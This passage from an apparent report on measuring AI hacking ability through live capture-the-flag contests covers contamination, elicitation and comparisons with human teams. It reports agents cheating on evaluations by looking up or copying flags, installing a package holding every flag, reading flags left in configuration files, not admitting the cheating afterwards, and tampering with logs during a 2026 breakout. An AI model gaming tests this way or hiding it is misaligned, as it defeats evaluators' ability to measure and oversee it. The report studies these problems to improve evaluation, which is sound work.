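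CTFusion solves this with a proxy, a program that passes messages between the agents and the scoring site. Agents submit their flags to the proxy, which keeps a separate list of solved challenges for each agent. When an agent finds the first correct flag for a challenge, the proxy forwards it to the contest. The proxy checks later submissions itself and tells only the agent that submitted the flag whether it was right. The challenge stays marked as unsolved for the other agents, while the public scoreboard shows one solve by one team. Each agent also runs in its own container, an isolated software environment, so it can't read another agent's work. The system works with CTFd, a free platform that ran at least 45 of the 192 online contests held between January and August 2025.

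Lee and colleagues entered five contests in July and August 2025: CubeCTF, UIUCTF, WWCTF, SekaiCTF and scriptCTF. For comparison, they used 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, a collection of CSAW challenges from 2017 to 2023. They ran three models in each of two harnesses, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. Each agent had three tries at each challenge, at about $3 a try, and a challenge counted as solved if any try succeeded.

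| Harness and model | Live contests | NYU CTF Bench |
|---|---|---|
| EnIGMA, GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| EnIGMA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.8% | 17.2% |
| EnIGMA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| D-CIPHER, GPT-4.1 | 5.1% | 14.4% |
| D-CIPHER, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| D-CIPHER, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| Average | 6.3% | 14.4% |

These models are old, and current ones solve far more, so only the comparison between old and live challenges matters. All six combinations of model and harness had at least about twice the success rate on the old challenges. GPT-4.1 had the highest average on both sets, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that a static benchmark can rank models correctly even when it exaggerates their ability. However, the live ranking is based on very few flags. The percentages correspond to 176 live challenges, so with the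 D-CIPHER harness the three models solved nine, ten and nine. GPT-4.1 had the highest live average only because it solved 17 with EnIGMA.

Lee and colleagues then tested lookup by adding a web search tool to D-CIPHER and rerunning it on the old challenges. Across three models and 180 tasks, solves rose from 68 (12.59%) to 130 (24.07%), an increase far too large to be chance. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts. In 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it used a write-up. One agent discovered that the benchmark's makers had published a software package containing every flag. It installed the package and printed the flag it needed.

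The 62 extra solves are close to the 71 cheating attempts, so lookup probably explains most of the increase. Some of the searching was legitimate. On a 2023 challenge called "target_practice", the agent read general guides to CTF techniques, then examined the program and broke it without finding a solution to copy. The version without web access also solved that challenge. The prompt encouraged lookup, because it required every plan to begin with a web search and its example plan suggested researching "techniques and solutions". The experiment therefore shows how much lookup can inflate a score, but not how often agents would do this unprompted.

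Kouremetis and colleagues provide better evidence on that question. They gave 22 newer models web access and 23 medium-difficulty challenges from *Cybench*, with no instruction about cheating. Of the 210 successes, 78 (37%) involved cheating, nearly always by web search. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, an earlier CAISI review by Hamin and Edelman, reports successful cheating in at least 0.3% of CAISI's *Cybench* logs. The models in that review were older, and the two figures are not directly comparable, because Kouremetis and colleagues gave their agents dedicated search tools, counted suspicious searches whether or not they produced the answer, and divided by successes instead of by all attempts.

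A model that cheats on a challenge may still be able to solve it. Without instructions against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 challenges, only eight of them cleanly. When Kouremetis and colleagues told it not to look for solutions online or read flags from the test's own files, it passed 20, all cleanly. Counting only the eight earlier clean passes would have badly underestimated the model. Lookup can therefore make a score too high or too low, depending on whether cheated passes count. The model may also have relied partly on memory for the 20 clean passes, since the challenges and their write-ups had been public for years.

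### How much of the gap is contamination?

Agents in the main CTFusion comparison had no search tool, so lookup is unlikely to explain why they did so much better on old challenges. The remaining explanations are memory and a difference in difficulty. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues reran the D-CIPHER harness on the old challenges with an added instruction: "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment." They tested only GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available. Together, the two models solved 49 of 360 tasks without the instruction and 35 with it.

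The live results for the same harness and models allow a rough decomposition:

- old challenges, ordinary prompt: 13.6%
- old challenges, with the instruction: 9.7%
- live challenges, ordinary prompt: about 5.4%

The instruction cut the gap between old and live challenges by 3.9 percentage points, from 8.2 to 4.3. If its only effect was to stop the models from using memorised solutions, memory would account for a little under half the original gap, and difficulty could account for the rest.

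The instruction may not have worked as intended, because it can't make a model forget a solution, and a model may not be able to tell whether an idea comes from a write-up or from general knowledge. Some of the remaining 4.3 points could therefore still be due to memory. But all 4.3 points could also be due to difficulty, since the live contests were somewhat harder on average by the rough weights that the contest-listing site CTFtime assigns.

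The instruction may also have lowered scores for reasons other than blocking remembered solutions. Read literally, it forbids all knowledge from training, including how ciphers work and which programming mistakes are dangerous. A model that tried to obey would do worse even on a challenge it had never seen. Lee and colleagues report the instruction's effect only on the old challenges. They could have given the same instruction on the live challenges, which had no published solutions to remember, and subtracted any drop in scores there from the drop on the old ones.

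A narrower instruction seems to avoid the problem. Kouremetis and colleagues banned particular actions, such as searching for the solution, but not the use of general knowledge. Models averaged 9.5 successes each without the instruction and 9.7 with it, while the share of successes that involved cheating fell from 37% to 15%. This shows that a ban can reduce cheating without making models worse at hacking. It doesn't measure how much they relied on memory, because the rules didn't forbid remembering a solution.

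The fall from 49 solves to 35 is also weak evidence on its own. If the two sets of results were independent, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten. Both runs used the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might be clearer, but the totals don't show which tasks changed. The evidence is therefore strong that lookup inflates scores on old challenges, and much weaker that memory does. New challenges guard against both, so the case for live contests doesn't depend on how much each contributes.

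### How long a challenge stays fresh

A model with web access can look up the solution to a challenge as soon as somebody posts it, which players often do within hours of the contest's end. Without web access, a model could still have memorised the solution, but not if its training data ended before the contest, however long ago the contest was. GPT-4.1's knowledge runs to June 2024, so the contests of summer 2025 would still be a fair test of it today if it had no web access. They might not be a fair test of a model trained in 2026. Testers usually have to trust the developer about when the training data ended, because outsiders can't inspect the data of a closed model.

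Some write-ups end up in training data by accident, but researchers also collect them deliberately. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned 658 challenges from contests held between 2011 and 2025 into an environment for training agents. They also gathered 8,361 write-ups and found matches for 150 of the challenges. They removed the flags and gave the write-ups to a model as hints, which raised its success by up to 64% in relative terms. They then trained other models on 486 successful runs with the hints removed. The collection dates from July 2025 and already included contests from that year, so a challenge can go from competition to training material within months.

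The trained models improved by up to 9.9 percentage points on three benchmarks. Zhuo and colleagues had removed challenges that overlapped with those benchmarks from the training data, so the models had probably learned techniques that work on other tasks. Training on a challenge's write-up can therefore ruin that challenge as a test and also make a model better at hacking in general. He and colleagues find that CTF platforms across the field are now used for training as well as testing. In one of their examples, a small model trained on 300 write-ups matched a model ten times its size.

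This makes new challenges of a familiar type steadily easier for AI. To test whether models can deal with something unfamiliar, an organiser has to write a challenge that requires a different method from the old ones, which is much more work than changing the story and file names.

Answers can also leak while a contest is still running. A player may pass a flag to a friend on another team, or post it in a chat channel where an agent with web access could find it. Organisers could also expose a flag by mistake. CAISI discovered that agents in its *Cybench* tests had found a flag accidentally left in a configuration file, and the same could happen in a live event. In these cases, an agent can submit the correct flag without solving the challenge, even though the challenge is new and nobody has published a write-up.

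The usual defence against sharing is to give each team its own flag. Some challenges already generate the flag when they start up, so organisers can make it different in every team's copy. Another team's flag then scores nothing, and submitting it shows the organisers which team it came from. This is harder to arrange when everybody downloads the same file. Individual flags also don't stop anyone from following a write-up. In the CTFusion lookup experiment, they would have blocked the 63 copied answers but not the eight uses of write-ups, and some of the agents that copied a flag would presumably have read the write-up instead.

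### Comparing the remedies

Live contests are the only common remedy that deals with both contamination and answer lookup while letting outsiders take part. The other methods remain useful, partly because nobody can rerun a live contest for a model released the following month.

| Remedy | Memorised solutions | Answer lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Live contest | Prevents, if the challenges are really new | Prevents, until flags leak or write-ups appear |
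| Private task set | Prevents, while the tasks stay secret | Prevents, while the tasks stay secret |
| Canary string | Reduces, if developers filter their data | No effect |
| Blocked web access | No effect | Prevents, unless the answer is in the test environment |
| Logged web access | No effect | Detects afterwards |

Private task sets are hard to keep secret, because testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers means sending the tasks there. Angulo and colleagues add that keeping the tasks secret doesn't help if the material behind them is public. If a tester writes a private challenge around a flaw that security researchers described in 2024, the model may well have been trained on that description, even if it was never trained on the challenge.

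A canary string is a unique run of characters that the makers of a test put in its files. Developers can search their training data for the string and discard any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on the files. The method takes little effort, but it depends on developers doing the filtering. It also fails for published write-ups, where CTFs are most exposed. Players have no reason to include the canary in a write-up, so the solution stays in the training data even if the filter removes the original challenge.

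Blocking the web stops most lookup but also takes away tools that a real attacker would have. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* lists legitimate uses of the web that CAISI saw in cyber tests, including installing software, reading documentation and consulting a public database of factorised numbers, which helps with some ciphers. CAISI now lets agents install software and visit approved sites. AISI has left internet access on in some tests because a capable human attacker would have it. Internet access is a bad fit for *Cybench*-style tasks because their answers are online.

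A benchmark can let agents search the web if the answers aren't online. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents judge whether known flaws in software components are exploitable. Agents can search for anything, but security experts wrote the correct answers by hand for the benchmark and haven't published them. A live CTF also combines open search with unpublished answers, but only for the weekend it runs.

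When models can search the web during a test, someone has to read the logs to check whether they looked up the answers. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked had tried to cheat in its cyber tests at least some of the time, including by searching for solutions. When asked about it afterwards, the models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reviews the logs by hand before it publishes a capability result.

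No simple filter can replace that review. Milner and colleagues tried to detect unearned flags from the single command that first displayed the flag. Their detector marked 29% of the unearned flags as suspect, but also 28% of the flags that agents had captured with a real attack, so it was useless. Whether a command is legitimate analysis or a shortcut can depend on what came before it. Even a full log is no use if the agent has tampered with it, as happened in July 2026 when models broke out of a test.

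CAISI found that AI reviewers judged logs much more reliably when they could compare them with the intended solution. Contest organisers have that solution before anyone else. If they collect logs, as CSAW does, they could use it to check each captured flag during the contest, before any write-ups appear.

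## Elicitation and the use of many independent teams

A flag that passes the checks for memory and lookup sets a lower bound on what a model can do. How close that bound is to the model's real ability depends on elicitation, or how well the testers got the model to perform. There is strong evidence that elicitation makes a large difference, but much less evidence that good elicitation requires many independent teams.

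### The gap between a score and an ability

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques, which testers apply after a model is trained. They can prompt the model to plan, give it a command line or internet access, or let it produce several answers and keep the best. They can also put it in a harness that makes it revise its work, or have several copies criticise one another. AISI cites research that found gains comparable to those from using 5 to 20 times more computing power in training.

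The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a tester reports and the score the same model would get with the best possible elicitation. Nobody can observe the best possible score, so a gap is revealed only when somebody else gets a higher score from the same model. If one team reports that a model solves 40% of a set of challenges and another team gets it to solve 90%, the first team's gap was at least 50 percentage points. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that without a description of the elicitation, a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about one test configuration.

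### Two benchmark scores that rose

Petrov and Volkov begin their case for crowdsourcing with two benchmarks on which early testers badly underestimated AI. One is CyberSecEval 2, which Meta released in 2024. In its buffer-overflow tests, the model has to exploit a program that writes more data than a storage area can hold. Meta gave the model the program's source code and asked for an answer straight away, without letting it write out its reasoning or run the program. Meta concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt this kind of attack and defence.

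Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown software flaws, thought the test was unrealistically hard. They built a harness called Naptime, which let a model browse the code, run Python scripts, watch the program in a debugger and have its answers checked automatically. The top score on buffer overflows rose from 5% to 100%. On "advanced memory corruption", where the model must make a program crash, it rose from 24% to 76%.

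Models using Naptime also got up to 20 tries at each task. The results for GPT-4 Turbo show how much of the gain came from the harness and how much from the extra tries. The scores include partial credit.

| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 try | Meta's prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Memory corruption | 32% | 42% | 36% | 76% |
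| Memory corruption, shortcut removed | 26% | 32% | 32% | 55% |

The harness accounted for most of the improvement on buffer overflows. On memory corruption, it made little difference in a single try, and most of the benefit came from combining it with repeated tries. The headline rise from 24% to 76% also exaggerates the effect. The 24% came from a model that Glazunov and Brand didn't retest, while GPT-4 Turbo had scored 16% in Meta's paper. Glazunov and Brand also improved crash detection, which by itself doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-try score to 32%. Some of the test programs had an unintended, much easier way to crash, and once that was removed, the best score by any model was 58%.

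A small change to the prompt can matter as much as a new set of tools. Meta's buffer-overflow prompt left out the fact that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score in 20 tries with Naptime went from 26% to as much as 72%. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime with the original prompt. Smaller models struggled to use several tools in sequence.

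The other benchmark is *InterCode*, where the reported score rose from 40% to 92%. Petrov and Volkov attribute both figures to GPT-4o, but the 40% is from the older GPT-4. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) also left out 15 of the 100 tasks, mostly because they depended on web resources that were no longer available, and allowed five tries at each of the rest.

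Their own baseline gives a fairer comparison. On the same 85 tasks, GPT-4o solved 26 in one try and 43 in ten with the original harness, and 79 (92%) in five tries with the improved one. Adding OpenAI's o1-preview to do the planning raised the total to 81 (95%).

The improvements were all simple. The agent could see its full history, had the usual hacking tools installed, wrote down its reasoning before each command and made a plan partway through. Removing any one component reduced the best agent's total by two to eight solves. Memorization may also have helped, since an agent sometimes guessed flags that belonged to other tasks. But anything GPT-4o had memorized was also available to it in the original harness, so contamination alone is unlikely to explain a jump from 43 to 79.

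The two cases are good evidence that a first published score can be far too low. They're weaker evidence for crowdsourcing, because each time it took only one more small team, with a different approach, to close the gap. In the InterCode case, that team was Palisade's own and included Petrov and Volkov.

### What repeated tries can add

Testers often report a statistic called pass@k, which is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k separate runs. AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes pass rates as the main statistic in its tests of models before release. If each try at a task succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

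1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each try has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries and a 96% chance in thirty. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tries. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, complain that Anthropic allowed Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 30 attempts on some challenges without disclosing the cost or the design of the agent in its system card.

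The formula applies to one task at a time, so it should be applied to each task separately and the results averaged. Using the average success rate for a whole benchmark gives badly wrong predictions. In the original InterCode harness, GPT-4 solved 47% of the 85 tasks in one try. Putting 0.47 into the formula predicts that it would solve 99.8% in ten tries, but it actually solved 62% because the tasks differed too much in difficulty. If a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, its average is 50% however many tries it gets.

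The attempts must also be independent, so each should start from a clean copy of the challenge with no memory of earlier ones. Someone must then be able to tell which attempt worked, which is easy in a CTF because the scoring site accepts only the right flag.

Repeated attempts can't make up for a missing tool. If a challenge requires a debugger and the harness doesn't have one, the chance of success on each attempt may be close to zero, and a hundred attempts won't help much. Another team's harness might raise that chance, which is the main reason to invite other teams.

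### AI vs. Humans

Palisade Research and Hack The Box tested the idea in a 48-hour contest called AI vs. Humans, from 14 to 16 March 2025. It had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering and a prize pool of $7,500. Of the 403 registered teams, 158 solved at least one challenge. To make entry easy for AI teams, the organisers chose challenges that an agent could solve on its own computer, without connecting to a live target. They aimed for challenges of which Palisade's React&Plan agent, the design from the InterCode work, would solve about half.

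| Agent | Solved, of 20 | Overall rank | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 | Custom, about 500 hours of development |
| Palisade's Claude Code | 19 | 21 | Off the shelf, with a prompt for CTFs |
| FCT | 19 | 30 | Not described |
| Imperturbable | 19 | 33 | Existing tools, 17 hours of adaptation |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 | Not described |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 | Not described |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 | 66 | Palisade's earlier design |

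Sources count the AI entrants differently. Petrov and Volkov list these seven agents from six teams, with four agents on 19. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) counts eight AI teams, with five on 19. Neither source explains the difference.

The winning agent may also not have been fully autonomous. Petrov and Volkov say all the contestants were, but *CAI* (2025), by the agent's developers, describes it as mostly autonomous with minimal human supervision. The developers stopped it after three hours, by which time it had captured all 19 of its flags.

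The details of the harnesses are evidence against Petrov and Volkov's claim that the four scores of 19 highlight the power of crowdsourcing. Imperturbable's developer spent 17 hours adapting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the EnIGMA harness, mostly writing prompts, for example to stop the model from guessing a flag from the theme of the challenge. Palisade only gave Claude Code a prompt. Both entries matched the agent that had taken about 500 hours to build. Palisade's own Claude Code entry tied for the highest number of solves, so the other five teams added no flags to what Palisade could have found alone.

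If Palisade had entered only React&Plan, the other teams would have shown that AI could solve five more challenges than that agent did. Palisade had used React&Plan to set the difficulty, so without the contest it might have kept treating that agent as the standard. The contest therefore exposed a weak harness, though fixing it required only a product anyone could buy.

Easy challenges explain part of the high scores. React&Plan solved 14 of the 20, though Palisade had planned for about ten, and Hack The Box reports that 19 of about 150 active human teams solved all 20. With so many agents near the maximum, the contest couldn't show whether 500 hours of work had produced a better harness than 17 hours had. Harder challenges might have shown this. At Cyber Apocalypse a week later, where most challenges required a connection to another machine, CAI solved 20 of 62 and Palisade's Claude Code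 solved only five.

A strong base model probably explains much of the rest. At least two of the four top agents relied on Claude Code, and CAI's developers had found in other tests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model for their agent. All the AI teams also failed to solve the same challenge. Hack The Box guessed that the challenge was heavily obfuscated, or that solving it required running a program and inspecting its memory, which the company believed the agents couldn't do. The second guess is doubtful because agents like Claude Code routinely run programs.

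Good elicitation mattered, as the gap between 14 and 19 shows, but very little of it was enough for this set of challenges. Measuring what a crowd can add requires challenges that the best single team can't come close to finishing.

### The mathematics of taking the best team

Statistics gives a rough idea of how much a crowd should help. Suppose every team's score is an average plus two kinds of variation. One kind is common to all the teams, such as the strength of a popular base model or the difficulty of the challenges. The other belongs to each team, such as its prompts, tools and luck. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two teams, a score can be written as

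score = mean + SD × (√ρ × shared part + √(1−ρ) × own part),

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores, and both parts are random numbers with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) uses the same split for equally correlated variables.

The shared part raises or lowers everybody's score equally, so it doesn't affect who wins. The best team is the one with the largest own part. If those own parts follow a normal distribution, then

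expected best = mean + SD × √(1−ρ) × e(n),

where e(n) is the average value of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for two teams, 1.35 for seven and 1.70 for fourteen.

If teams' scores have an SD of 15 percentage points, the best of seven independent teams should score about 20 points above the average team (15 × 1.35). If their scores have a correlation of 0.8, because most teams use the same model and similar harnesses, the gain falls to about 9 points. Going from seven teams to fourteen adds another 5 points if the teams are independent, but only about 2 with a correlation of 0.8. An organiser may therefore learn more from a few teams with very different methods than from dozens that use the same agent.

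The SD in the formula includes variation between contests as well as between teams. Teams on one scoreboard all faced the same challenges, so the spread of their scores already excludes the variation between contests. An SD taken from a scoreboard therefore doesn't need the √(1−ρ) term, which would correct for correlation a second time.

AI vs. Humans shows how the formula can fail. The seven agents averaged 17.4 solves with an SD of 2.4, so the formula predicts a best score of about 20.6, which is above the maximum of 20. Scores near the maximum can't follow a normal distribution, and a contest that is too easy can't show how much the crowd might have added.

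A contest with a much larger field gives some idea of the diminishing returns from adding teams. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues count 155 AI teams in the November 2025 NeuroGrid CTF, where their CAI agent captured 41 of 45 flags and won $50,000. CAI finished with 33,917 points, 1,925 more than the runner-up, so the best score without it would have been only about 6% lower.

The winner of a large contest is often lucky as well as good, so it would probably score a little lower in a rerun. The winning score therefore overstates how reliably the agent performs, but it is still a valid lower bound on what the model can do, because the model did capture the flags.

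A tracker can also combine the teams' results. If one team solves a challenge that the winner missed, that still proves some AI system can solve it. The number of challenges solved by at least one AI team is therefore a better lower bound than the top score, although in AI vs. Humans both were 19.

### Harness against model

In a February 2026 study, Tang and colleagues, from William & Mary and IBM Research, tested more directly how much the harness matters. They used a 24-hour university contest with 17 challenges written for the event, and ran four harnesses on them: a commercial security agent that had done well in NeuroGrid, Claude Code, and research agents from the makers of NYU CTF Bench and *Cybench*. Each harness ran with three Anthropic models. The table shows how many of the 17 challenges each combination solved.

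| Harness | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The commercial agent with Sonnet 4.5 earned 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. The run took about four hours and cost $96.32 in model fees, or $95.32 according to another passage in the paper.

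Tang and colleagues' results suggest that the harness matters about as much as the model, although they conclude that the model is the dominant bottleneck. Switching from the worst harness to the best added nine solves for Sonnet 4.5, and switching from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5 in the best harness also added nine. But a better harness added only two solves for Haiku 3.5, and a better model added only two for the Cybench agent, so a high score required both a strong model and a good harness. Someone who had tested Sonnet 4.5 only with the Cybench agent would have reported three solves, no more than the much weaker Haiku 3.5 managed in any other harness.

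The two harnesses that researchers built for CTFs did worse than Claude Code, a general coding assistant. Tang and colleagues attribute this to restrictive tools. The research agents had to use special commands that the models may not have known well, and the NYU agent's network tool couldn't hold an interactive web session. Claude Code and the commercial agent could type ordinary commands and install whatever they needed. The research harnesses had been reasonable choices for older models, so a tester who keeps the same harness for consistency may underestimate each new model by more than the last.

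Every agent had up to three tries at each challenge, with a larger budget each time, but other conditions differed. Tang and colleagues tried six prompts for Claude Code and reported the best one, while the commercial agent's developers ran it themselves on a far more powerful machine. Some of the other agents lacked the administrator rights they needed for certain tools. These differences could have widened the gaps, though probably not enough to explain a difference between 3 solves and 12. The human players could use the same models through a chat assistant, so the second-place finish was not against unaided humans.

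One failure shows how a harness can hide a model's skill. A reverse-engineering challenge used a program with a graphical window, but the commercial agent's environment had no display, and the agent used up its budget trying to run the program. A person then told it to analyse the code without running it, gave it a list of common passwords that a firewall had blocked, and suggested looking at more of the program. With that help, the agent found the flag. This was one of two extra challenges that the developers solved by stepping in, and the two together would have put the agent first. The human and the agent share the credit for these flags, but at least the missing display and the blocked file were faults in the set-up.

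The results also show that a sharp drop in scores between easier and harder challenges can come from the harness. With Sonnet 4.5, the Cybench agent solved three of nine easy challenges in the William & Mary contest and none of the eight harder ones. The commercial agent, using the same model, solved eight of the easy ones and four of the harder ones. Developers still cite such drops as evidence that a model's ability is limited. Reflection tested the hacking ability of its Beam model with a general-purpose harness that it hadn't tuned for security work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) accepts that a stronger harness would probably raise the scores, but maintains that Beam's ability is clearly limited because its results drop so much between medium and hard challenges. Beam may well be as limited as Reflection thinks, but scores from one general-purpose harness aren't enough to show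 it.

### In-house evaluators and open contests

The main alternative to a crowd is a specialist team inside a developer or a government institute, which can start earlier. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the institute's role as finding risks before they reach the public, and AISI tests models with some of their safety filters disabled. Contest entrants usually have to wait for the public release and work with the filters on. The filters probably hinder skilled entrants less than beginners. In the William & Mary contest, 91% of the refusals human players received were in chats by people with little experience of using AI.

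In-house teams can also spend more on each attempt. This matters because AISI and the testing company Irregular found in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. In-house teams can build expertise too. Under AISI's elicitation protocol, researchers run pilot studies, fix obvious failures in the harness and share negative results so that colleagues don't repeat them. Contest teams have less reason to share what didn't work.

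In-house teams miss things. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside groups have reportedly used better harnesses to reveal more hacking ability in some models than pre-release testing had found. A specialist team may try dozens of prompts that all share the same mistaken assumption. It also has to stop at some point, while outsiders can keep improving their methods for as long as the model is available. AISI treats outsiders' release of a new agent framework as a reason to retest a model.

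How much a crowd adds depends on how good the in-house team already is. Suppose the in-house team scores 15 points above the average contest team. In the example with an SD of 15, the best of seven independent teams would beat it by about 5 points. If the teams' scores had a correlation of 0.8, the best of the seven would fall about 6 points short. The benefit also varies in the William & Mary results. Running the other three harnesses would have revealed nine more solvable challenges to a tester who had relied on the Cybench agent, but only one more to a tester who had used Claude Code.

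In-house testing will nearly always find more before a model's release, because it may be the only testing done. Contests are most likely to find something new in the months after release, especially when a model works differently from its predecessors and nobody yet knows which harness suits it. The contests' advantage shrinks as teams settle on the same few commercial agents, though Booz Allen's test suggests that harnesses still made a large difference in 2026.

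An evaluator can measure the crowd's contribution by entering its own agent, as Palisade did. If the agent matches the best outside team on challenges that no team has come close to completing, the evaluator has some reason to trust its earlier results. If it finishes well behind, the organisers can ask the winners for their harness and run it on the evaluator's private tasks, including those it used before the model's release.

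## Measuring AI against human teams

One argument for contests is that their results are easy to understand, for example, that an agent beat 90% of the human teams. But that percentage depends heavily on which teams entered and which of them are counted.

### One result, several percentiles

A scoreboard rank means little without the number of teams. Dividing the rank by that number gives a share, so 50th out of 1,000 is the top 5%. A percentile is the percentage of teams that did worse, which in this example is 95%. The teams included in the calculation are the reference group, and a public contest usually has several possible reference groups.

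Hack The Box's annual contest, Cyber Apocalypse, ran from 21 to 26 March 2025 and included an AI track. Of the 8,129 teams that registered, 3,994 solved at least one challenge. The best AI agent, CAI, solved 20 of the 62 challenges and ranked 859th. Palisade Research ran the other three agents.

| Agent | Solved, of 62 | Rank | Among registered teams | Among teams with a solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
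| CAI | 20 | 859 | top 11% | top 22% |
| Palisade's Claude Code | 5 | 2,496 | top 31% | top 62% |
| Palisade's Aider | 3 | 2,953 | top 36% | top 74% |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 2 | 3,199 | top 39% | top 80% |

Petrov and Volkov report both shares for CAI, rounded down to 10% and 21%, but in their conclusion they mention only that the best AI outperformed 90% of humans. More than half the teams in that comparison solved nothing, and some probably never opened a challenge. The choice of group matters even more for weak agents. React&Plan beat 60% of the registered teams by solving two challenges.

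Registered teams and teams with a solve are both valid comparison groups for an agent. The first includes everyone interested enough to sign up, and the second includes only people who made some progress. An official worried about skilled criminals would want to compare the agent with working professionals, but scoreboards don't list people's jobs. The best available substitute is the top few percent of teams, and CAI finished well below them.

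CAI's rank also depended on when it stopped. Its developers switched it off after three hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that it then stood 22nd, in the top 0.3% of registered teams. The human teams had days left to play, and CAI fell to 859th as others overtook it. The early rank overstates CAI's performance because many teams had barely started, while the final rank understates it because CAI used only a small part of the time available. Neither rank shows where CAI would have finished if it had kept going.

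The number of challenges solved doesn't depend on how other teams perform, but the success rate differs if flags are counted instead. Some challenges had more than one flag, so CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges (32%) but captured 30 of 77 flags (39%).

### One entrant in seven contests

Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions, held from February to June 2025. The two rounds of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC) had no list of challenges to solve.

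| Contest | Opponents | Solved | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDC Western qualifier, February | College teams | n/a | 10th of 28 (top 36%) |
| picoCTF, March | Mainly school pupils | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 (top 3%) |
| AI vs. Humans, March | Open to all | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 (top 19%) |
| CCDC Western regional, March | College teams that had qualified | n/a | 6th of 9 (top 67%) |
| PlaidCTF, April | Expert CTF teams | 0 | no solves |
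| DEF CON qualifier, April | The strongest CTF teams | 0 | no solves |
| Airbnb, June | Invited technology companies | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 (top 22%) |

The DEF CON qualifier began less than a month after picoCTF ended, so Claude's hacking ability is unlikely to have declined in between. A reader might have concluded from the picoCTF result alone that AI was already better than nearly everyone at hacking, or from the DEF CON result alone that it posed no threat. People can therefore support almost any conclusion by choosing which contest to cite.

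An AI can score zero in a contest and still match a typical human team. Claude solved no challenges at PlaidCTF, but neither did about 70% of the teams that entered, so it did as well as the median team. Contests are most informative when the agent and a typical human team each solve some of the challenges but not nearly all.

The two defence results probably overstate how well Claude did compared with the human teams. In the qualifier, the attackers attacked Claude less aggressively than they attacked the human teams. In the regional round, the human teams also had to defend physical equipment such as security cameras, which Anthropic couldn't reproduce for Claude.

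Some of the other results make Claude look worse than it was. At AI vs. Humans, a two-day contest, the researcher responsible for launching Claude was moving into a new apartment and started it 32 minutes late. The contest ranked teams with equal scores by speed. Anthropic calculates that with an on-time start and the same challenges solved, Claude would have placed 22nd instead of 30th, and first among the AI teams instead of fourth.

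Poor tools lowered Claude's placing and also made its results harder to credit to Claude alone. At picoCTF, Claude made its slowest progress when a researcher was typing the challenges into a chat window and discussing them with it. It did much better with access to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common hacking tools. The top 3% result therefore partly reflects Claude working with a person. At AI vs. Humans, Claude read the files and submitted the flags by itself while the researcher carried boxes.

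In the first defence round, Anthropic accidentally gave Claude an outdated version of the tool it used to issue commands. One server also played an aquarium animation whenever anyone logged in. A human player would have ignored it, but the animation was drawn in text and filled Claude's working memory. The software then summarised what had happened and passed the summary to a new copy of Claude, which lost track of the login attempt.

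### Time horizons

An agent's rank in a contest depends on who else entered. Its time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks it can do, is meant to measure its ability on a scale that doesn't change with the field. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software tasks.

An analyst finds out how long each challenge takes a human and records whether the AI solved it. The analyst then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that shows the AI's chance of success falling from near 100% to near 0% as the challenges get longer. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

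The horizontal axis uses the logarithm of time, so each doubling takes up the same distance. This makes sense because going from 5 minutes to 10 is a much bigger change in a task than going from 5 hours to 5 hours and 5 minutes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to mathematics problems, gives METR's formula. With logarithms to base 2, it is

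chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(h/t))),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon, e is about 2.718, and s is the slope, or how sharply success falls with each doubling of the time. The analyst chooses the h and s that best fit the recorded successes and failures.

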